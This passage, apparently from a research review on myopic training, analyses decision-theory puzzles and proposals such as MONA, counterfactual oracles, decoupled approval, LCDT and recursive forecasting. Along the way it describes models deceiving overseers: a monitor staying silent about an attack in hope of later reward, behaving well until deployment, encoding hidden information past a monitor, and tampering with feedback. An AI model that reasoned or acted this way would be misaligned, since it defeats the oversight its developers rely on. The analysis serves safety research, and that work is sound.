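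*Open Problems with Myopia* gives a second example of short-sighted agents cooperating under uncertainty. Two agents each get 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. An agent never does worse by defecting, so short-sighted agents defect. But suppose there is a 50% chance that the environment swaps their actions before assigning rewards. A lone defector then gets 2 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 0.5, less than the 1 it would get by cooperating. Cooperating is also better against a defector, averaging 0.5 versus −1. With these rewards, any chance of a swap above one third makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does.

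An AI that can't tell training from deployment is in a similar position. It might behave deceptively even if this slightly lowers its expected reward in training, because it may already be in deployment, where it would benefit immediately. Clear evidence of which one it is in would remove this motive, but would also make it easier for a model to behave well only in training.

### Paying for the chance to exist

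Another example has two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the agent +1. DEFERENCE gives the agent -1 and the previous episode's agent +10. The previous agent may have decided whether to let this one run by predicting which button it would press, in which case only agents that defer get to exist. An agent that overlooks this possibility might reason that it already exists and should take the +1. Decision theorists call a case like this a counterfactual mugging, because the agent accepts a loss on account of what would have happened if it were the kind of agent that refuses.

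The rewards in the example are not quite enough to make this work. An agent that exists only because it defers ends up with −1 if no later agent compensates it, which is worse than the 0 it would get by never running. It has to gain something else from existing. If it also gets 5 from other work in the episode, a policy of deferring gives it a total of 4, while under a policy of stopping it never runs and gets 0.

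Functional and updateless agents would then defer. A causal agent would press STOP, because doing so now can't undo its creation, and so would an evidential agent that is certain it exists. Even a causal agent might defer if it suspects that it is the simulation its predecessor is running, because its choice would then affect what happens next.

The predecessor doesn't need a simulation, since it could reason about what its successor would do. A deployed model might similarly reason about whether anyone would have deployed it if it weren't disposed to serve its earlier versions' values. It might then serve them a little if that meant giving up almost no reward. This seems the least likely of these cases in practice, because it requires a model to give up reward for something it already has.

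### Would a causal reasoner stay one?

*Open Problems with Myopia* argues that a myopic agent wouldn't keep following causal decision theory, though the theory looks well suited to it. A causal agent won't match its predecessor's action or give up reward in return for having been created. But on many decision problems it gets less reward than functional or updateless agents do, so it would modify itself to accept such deals.

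The argument seems weaker for an agent that values only present reward. If it modified itself to leave the button alone, it would lose the +1 and could not undo its predecessor's choice, so only later episodes would benefit. It would have a reason to change only if the benefit came within the episode. For example, an agent negotiating all day with people who can predict its behaviour might do better by becoming one that keeps its promises. Longer episodes provide more such opportunities, so an agent could abandon causal reasoning solely to increase its present reward, then apply its new reasoning to its predecessors too.

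### What training rewards

Training can also discourage these deals. One commenter on the post argued that policy-gradient training, which makes actions more likely when they score well, teaches reward-seekers to defect in prisoner's dilemmas and to refuse counterfactual muggings. The commenter also expected it to teach them not to pay in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the traveller will pay once they reach town. The traveller gains nothing by paying then, because the rescue has already happened.

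In the button example, suppose the policy presses with probability $p$, independently in each episode. The average reward is then $1 - 10p$ in episodes where the agent presses and $-10p$ in episodes where it refrains. Pressing scores 1 higher for every value of $p$, so training raises $p$ until the agent always presses. The average reward over all episodes is $-9p$, which falls from 0 to −9 as $p$ rises from 0 to 1. The update treats the predecessor's choice as fixed, much as a stop-gradient would, so an agent that refrains for superrational reasons earns 1 less than if it had pressed. Training therefore weakens either the reasoning or its influence on the agent's actions.

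Experiments with simple learners fit this. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that small networks trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in social dilemmas adopted greedy strategies that left them worse off. Researchers then developed opponent shaping, which accounts for how agents affect one another as they learn. LOLA, the first such algorithm, can find tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move) in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. So cooperation can depend on whether training credits an agent for its influence on other learners. But these networks were too simple to reason about their resemblance to other agents, so they provide little evidence about a model that can.

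The commenter noted that the result would differ if selection acted on whole policies instead of single actions, as in population-based training. Such selection compares policies by their value, $-9p$, so it favours agents that never press.

The commenter's argument also assumes that training includes situations like the button and that the model isn't behaving well merely to protect its goals. If no episode in training affects another, a model that would cooperate with its predecessors loses no reward for that tendency. The commenter was more worried about a model that thinks it may be in a simulation and acts to please whoever runs it. In training, that would probably mean doing whatever earns ordinary reward, so training would discourage such behavior only weakly, if at all.

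It may also be hard to tell why an agent leaves the button alone, because any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. The agent could want to leave the button alone in each episode. A model whose goal in every episode is to do well under gradient descent would be more dangerous, since it would be both myopic and deceptive. *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that such a model is unlikely because its goal is more complicated than most reasonable training objectives, and because training probably couldn't reach it by steps that each improve performance.

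### Counting every effect

A capable model might also question the restriction itself. In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Rohin Shah described an idealized training process outside the universe that simulates all of history, scores the agent at the end, improves it and starts again. The resulting agent would count every effect of its choices, including those that arise because others predict what it will do. Demski calls this full agency. Real training happens inside the world and uses fragments such as single questions or episodes, so it misses some of the agent's effects.

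Shah's doubt is that a model able to reason would start using the routes training ignored. This applies only to a model trying to maximize something about the whole of history. An agent that values only present reward has no reason to care about later episodes, even if it learns that it affects them. It does have a reason to use every route to its present reward, including people's reactions to its announcements. Shah's argument is therefore convincing when training has restricted only the routes an agent uses, but much less convincing when the agent values only present reward.

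Demski had some sympathy with Shah's view. He had tended to assume that agents move towards full agency and that attempts to engineer anything less would fail. He also wrote that a process that doesn't select for or against an effect can still produce agents that care about it. But he saw partial agency everywhere in nature, and thought full agency seemed to depend on it, because even a full agent has to change its beliefs to fit the world instead of changing the world to fit them.

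He replied to Shah, drawing on evolution, that training can encourage partial agency while the rules of the game hold. Natural selection rewards a gene for reproducing more than its rivals, so a gene can spread either by helping its carrier reproduce or by harming its rivals' reproduction. Selection also favours genes that do well in the existing population, even though their spread changes that population, so a species can evolve towards extinction. For an AI, changing the rules as humans did might mean seizing control of the process that scores it.

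Shah still suspected that any form of partial agency that training could encourage would either handicap a powerful AI too much or fail to work. It might fail, for instance, if powerful AI has to come from inner optimizers. Demski's condition doesn't answer this, because a network able to change the rules is the kind that worries Shah. But an agent that wanted only its present reward would have a reason to break the rules only if it could benefit before the episode ended.

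### Rewards that arrive long afterwards

"Present reward" can mean reward that arrives during the episode, or reward for what the agent does during the episode, whenever it arrives. An agent that values the second kind may care a great deal about who controls its score in ten years.

Mallen devoted a February 2026 post, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, to this possibility and summarized the idea that May in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*. Whoever ends up in power, human or AI, could reward past AIs for helping. This would take very few resources, so Mallen thinks it reasonable to expect that someone will do it. A reward-seeker that expects its developers to lose control might then help their opponents, even if those opponents have never communicated with it. Mallen considers this plausible but quite uncertain.

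Suppose an AI monitors another AI and gets a reward of 1 for reporting an attack. If it stays silent, there is a chance $q$ that the attacker takes over and later credits it with a reward of $R$. Silence has the higher expected reward when $qR$ is greater than 1, so with $R = 1{,}000$ even a 0.2% chance is enough. But if the monitor gives no extra value to rewards above the usual maximum of 1, staying silent is never better than reporting. The danger depends heavily on whether a model would give extra value to rewards far larger than any it received in training.

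A future power could also run many simulations of the present situation and reward the simulated AIs that helped it. Mallen calls this "anthropic capture". Even an AI that values only reward within the episode might help if it couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation, because it could be rewarded at once. The agent that doesn't know its step might leave the button alone for a similar reason.

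It is less clear why the winner would pay. Once the winner is in power, the help has already been given, so the winner gains nothing from the payment itself, just as a rescued hitchhiker gains nothing from paying the driver. A winner that reasons causally would pay only for some further benefit, such as a reputation for keeping promises. The AI that hopes for payment doesn't need any special decision theory, because an AI that reasons causally would also help whenever it thought payment was likely enough.

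Mallen expects distant incentives to matter most when an AI does or monitors high-stakes work, because many actors would want to influence its decisions. Developers could respond by making their continued control look likely and by giving reward-seekers most of what they seek while they appear to cooperate. Developers could also try to train models to respond only to incentives the developers administer. One proposal is to train copies of a model in situations that look identical, each with a reward function designed by different people, and deploy only the copy trained on the developers' own reward function.

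## What could limit the reasoning as well as the updates?

Developers who don't want a model to act on later effects can change what training rewards, what the model can know or affect, or what the model values. A stop-gradient changes only what training rewards. Context swapping also changes only what training rewards, by moving learners between environments so that when one gives up reward, a different one gets the later benefit. Under either method, a model that already values later effects may keep valuing them, as long as it gives up no reward for them during training.

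### Approval in place of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through several steps that wouldn't work on their own. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for all the rewards that follow it in the episode. MONA credits it only for

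$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The model can therefore learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer.

The researchers compared the two kinds of training on three tasks:

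| Task | How a model can cheat | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct tests that are too easy | High reward, poor programs | Lower reward, better programs |
| Remove the nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan | Hide the nationality in the new text | Decisions depend on nationality | Decisions don't depend on it |
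| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera, then push in two boxes | Blocks the camera if the horizon is long enough | Pushes in one box |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, and had two steps per episode. Both kinds of training used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward also counted towards the first. In the programming task, another language model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The cheating strategy appeared under both kinds of training, but only ordinary training strengthened it.

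In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, so the ordinary model learned to convey it through tone instead. One Welsh applicant, for whom the right decision was to accept, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model's response described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, the response included a warning that the applicant had very little disposable income. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

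A poor choice of approval can again reward a step for its later results. In another experiment, a frozen model finished each loan application, and its result served as the approval for the first step. The model in training again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the frozen model responded to the tone. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when someone carries it out.

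MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. It could also mislead the overseer about its proposed action. Performance may also suffer, since an overseer won't approve of a brilliant move that no human understands. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, but think it may become necessary once models can outwit the people and programs that monitor them.

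Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. But they assume the agent is trying to maximize its reward, so the proof doesn't apply to a network that has learned some other goal. They acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning provides, and that a model may still pursue a multi-step hack because of a "character" its developers gave it. Carlsmith worries that rewarding actions for their expected long-term effects makes long-term goals more likely, and MONA's approval rewards actions this way. A model with such a goal could earn approval throughout training and pursue the goal once deployed.

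### Removing the opportunity

Other designs prevent the network from affecting the results used to train it. The simplest is to train only on historical data. Because every answer in that data is already fixed, Byrnes sees no incentive for such a predictor to learn manipulation.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, are also fairly hopeful about predictors, because prediction is a simple objective and so perhaps easy for a network to learn. But they list many things that a language model trained on text might turn out to be, including a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, an agent that maximizes its long-run accuracy, and a deceptive agent seeking power. They warn that knowing only that a model learned to predict isn't enough to use it safely for anything, because its behaviour on new kinds of input could be arbitrary. Their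 own proposals assume a model that makes each prediction as good as possible and never distorts one to make later ones easier.

After deployment, an agent that cares about long-run accuracy could slant its forecasts to make people more predictable. It might also easily recognize when to start, since all its training data would come from before a certain date.

A counterfactual oracle can keep learning after people start to consult it. Each time it answers a question, chance determines whether anyone will read the answer. The developers score only the unread answers, by later comparing them with what happened, and train the oracle on those scores.

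Suppose an event has probability 0.45 when nobody reads the answer, and $0.3 + 0.5p$ when people read an announcement of $p$. If the developers hide a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers, the expected loss is

$$\varepsilon\left[(p-0.45)^2 + 0.2475\right],$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.45$ for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. This is a real advantage over a stop-gradient. The stop-gradient leaves the loss itself lowest at 1, so an inner optimizer that seeks the best score still has a reason to announce 1. Here it has none, even if it understands people's reactions perfectly. The drawback is that the oracle tells its readers what would have happened if they hadn't read its answer. Once they read 0.45, the true probability is 0.525.

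An inner optimizer with longer-range values may care about what readers do even when it gets no score. Announcing 1 instead of 0.45 adds about 0.30 to the loss if the answer stays hidden. If the developers hide 1% of answers, the expected increase is only 0.003 per question, which the optimizer may accept in exchange for influencing everyone who reads the rest. Training penalizes the distortion, but only on the 1% of answers that lead to an update. If the oracle could tell that its developers had stopped hiding answers, it could influence readers without increasing its expected loss.

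An agent that acts in the world can't have its actions hidden in this way. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. Training uses only the supervisor's feedback on the action the agent asked about.

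Suppose the agent can do its task, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives. With ordinary training, doing the task brings feedback of 1 and pressing the button brings 10, so the agent learns to press. With decoupled approval, an agent that presses with probability $t$ gets average feedback of $1 + 10t$ when it asks about the task and $10t$ when it asks about the button. The average is 1 higher for the task at every value of $t$, so the agent learns to do the task.

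Uesato and colleagues prove that this works when tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action. In a simulated 3D environment, ordinary agents tampered, while decoupled agents didn't and still performed well. The method could fail if tampering changed the supervisor's view of some actions more than others. It is also easy to implement incorrectly. A version based on Q-learning learned to tamper when the researchers left out a correction for how often the agent asked about each action.

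*Open Problems with Myopia* argues that perfect decoupling is impossible, because a supervisor has to learn something about an action to judge it. If an agent plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda, a supervisor who reads the propaganda may be persuaded by it, but one who doesn't will be worse at predicting what the novel would do.

In the button example, pressing still adds 10 to the feedback that arrives. A network whose inner objective is to see high feedback therefore has a reason to press, even though training gives it no credit for pressing. During training, it can't press often without also asking about pressing often, and those questions bring lower feedback, so training makes it press less. But a network that held back until deployment could then press freely, because no one would be training it on the answers to its questions.

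### A planner that ignores its influence on others

The forum post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* tries to limit the reasoning itself. LCDT stands for "Lonely CDT", a variant of causal decision theory. An LCDT agent starts with a causal diagram of its situation that labels every agent's decisions, including its own future ones. Before choosing an action, it cuts the last link in every path from its present decision to any other decision. It then assumes that the other agents will behave as it would have expected before it made its choice. This is much like putting a stop-gradient in the planner instead of in the training calculation.

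An oracle that used LCDT could give honest forecasts even if it wanted only a good score. If it expected to announce $p_0$, it would take the event's probability to be $0.3 + 0.5p_0$ regardless of what it actually announced, so it would expect to score best by announcing that number. If it also predicted its own announcement correctly, it would announce 0.6.

Another example in the post is an agent that passes through several stages without knowing whether it is in training or deployed. Defecting earns 1 in training and 4 in deployment, and ends the run in both cases. Cooperating earns nothing and takes the agent to the next stage. With one training stage followed by one deployment stage, an agent that defects with probability $d$ earns $5d - 4d^2$ on average, which is highest when $d$ is 5/8. An agent that plans ahead therefore sometimes cooperates in training to reach deployment. An LCDT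 agent assumes it can't influence its overseer, so it sees nothing to gain by waiting and always defects.

Always defecting would let developers see the agent's bad intentions in training. In the comments, Hubinger said that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that misbehaves in deployment only if it also misbehaves in training, not an aligned agent. Developers could then find the problem in training and correct it.

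This severely limits what an LCDT agent can do. It sees no point in asking someone to open a door, and if a person decides its reward, all its actions look equally good to it. The post therefore suggests using LCDT mainly to simulate other reasoners, such as a hypothetical human who can consult copies of themselves. An LCDT simulator would have no reason to make its job easier by changing the person it was simulating.

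LCDT also depends on which things the agent labels as agents. An agent that represented a person as a collection of neurons, without labelling the whole as an agent, could manipulate that person as it would a machine. It doesn't rule out long-term plans either. The agent could start building a paperclip factory, expecting its future self to continue, as long as no other agent's decision came between its action and the result. A commenter pointed out that developers could prevent this by making the agent expect to do nothing in future, but then it also wouldn't think a problem through in several steps.

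Another commenter imagined an LCDT agent burning someone's kite. Because the agent can't account for its influence on other people's decisions, it must still expect the person to fly the kite. Almost any action with real consequences changes what somebody can do later, so the commenter argued that the agent must either believe that its actions achieve nothing or plan with contradictory beliefs.

Hubinger was willing to accept the contradiction because it arises only when the agent makes a decision, and it doesn't stop the agent from learning an accurate model of the world. The commenter replied that the agent would then accept arbitrarily bad effects on people in return for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger's answer was to simulate a human, since a good simulator wouldn't do what the human wouldn't do. But he agreed that there was a real concern if the simulator could work efficiently only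 by creating agents inside itself, because it would then misjudge how changes to its own calculations affected the result.

Even if LCDT worked as intended, developers would still need a way to get a trained network to use it. On historical data, an oracle using LCDT would give the same answers as an ordinary score-seeker, so training on that data couldn't favour one over the other. The post suggests building LCDT on top of a learned model of the world, or checking whether a network already reasons this way. Both would require knowing a lot about what happens inside the network.

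### Inspecting the network

Hubinger drew a similar conclusion in the comments on *Open Problems with Myopia*. He thought it would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce myopic cognition by rewarding behaviour alone, at least until researchers better understand the inductive biases of training. He expected training would have to act on the network's internal mechanisms, and he favoured a form of relaxed adversarial training, in which an overseer looks for conditions under which the network would behave badly and penalizes the network when it finds them. But the overseer would have to know what myopia looks like inside a network, which nobody had worked out.

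Researchers have since become much better at interpreting networks, but not good enough to determine what a network values. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

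Anthropic made its change partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative to monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading what a model writes is therefore becoming a weaker check on its plans.

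Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activations directly. In one study, Anthropic trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. The company says such techniques make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning.

These tools seem best suited to detecting when a model is considering something harmful. A preference that makes no difference in training is harder to find, because it may not be part of the model's reasoning then. For example, a traffic forecaster might never consider how to influence drivers until its forecasts reached them. Researchers could show it such situations in advance and monitor its internal activity, but the test would be less informative if the model recognized it as a test.

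### Relying on a model's short-sightedness

Arun's 2026 proposal, *Recursive forecasting*, relies on a limit, while the other proposals try to create or check one. It takes most of its ideas from Mallen and aims to get good long-range forecasts from a model that cares only about reward it will receive soon. Such a model might forecast next week's events very well because it expects a score next week. But if it were asked in August about a November election, it might instead write something that impresses a grader immediately.

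The solution is to divide the forecast into shorter ones. In August, developers ask the model what it will predict in September about its October forecast. In September, they ask what it will forecast in October and use the answer to score the August prediction. In October, they ask who will win the election and use the answer to score the September prediction. The election result then determines the score for the October forecast. Each instance of the model gets its reward within about a month. The October instance does best by forecasting the election accurately, so the September instance does best by predicting an accurate forecast, and the same applies to the August instance.

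This closely resembles TD(0), which trains each estimate to match the next one. But the main aim here is to give a capable model a reason to use its abilities, not to improve them through training. Developers have to convince the model that they will score it this way.

A simpler case with two forecasts shows why the short horizon matters. Suppose the model's best estimate in August is that a candidate has a 50% chance of winning, and that new polls will change this to either 70% or 30%, with equal probability. An honest September forecast of 70% or 30% has an expected squared error of 0.21. The honest August prediction of 50% misses the September forecast by 20 points either way, so its squared error is 0.04 and the total is 0.25. If the September forecast is 60% or 40% instead, its expected error rises to 0.22, but the August error falls to 0.01, and the total is 0.23. A September instance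 that optimizes only for its own reward therefore gives the honest forecast, while one that also optimizes for the August instance's reward moves its forecast towards 50%.

Arun mentions that instances might collude, but is unsure how serious this would be. The post discusses several other ways the method could fail. If the model expects AIs to seize control before the election, it may forecast whatever it thinks those AIs will reward. Its forecasts may also be self-fulfilling if they are public. For example, if it predicts that AI companies will abandon caution, each company might do so because it expects the others to. One possible remedy is a model that ignores its influence on other agents, as in LCDT, but the post notes that this has its own problems.

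The method also offers little protection if the model has long-term goals and its developers wrongly believe it is short-sighted. Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of winning, but every instance has the goal of making people believe it is 20%. If they all report 20%, each forecast matches the next one, and no error appears until after the election. The last instance then has an expected squared error of 0.52, instead of the 0.16 it would have had by reporting 80%, but by then people may have acted on the false forecast for months.
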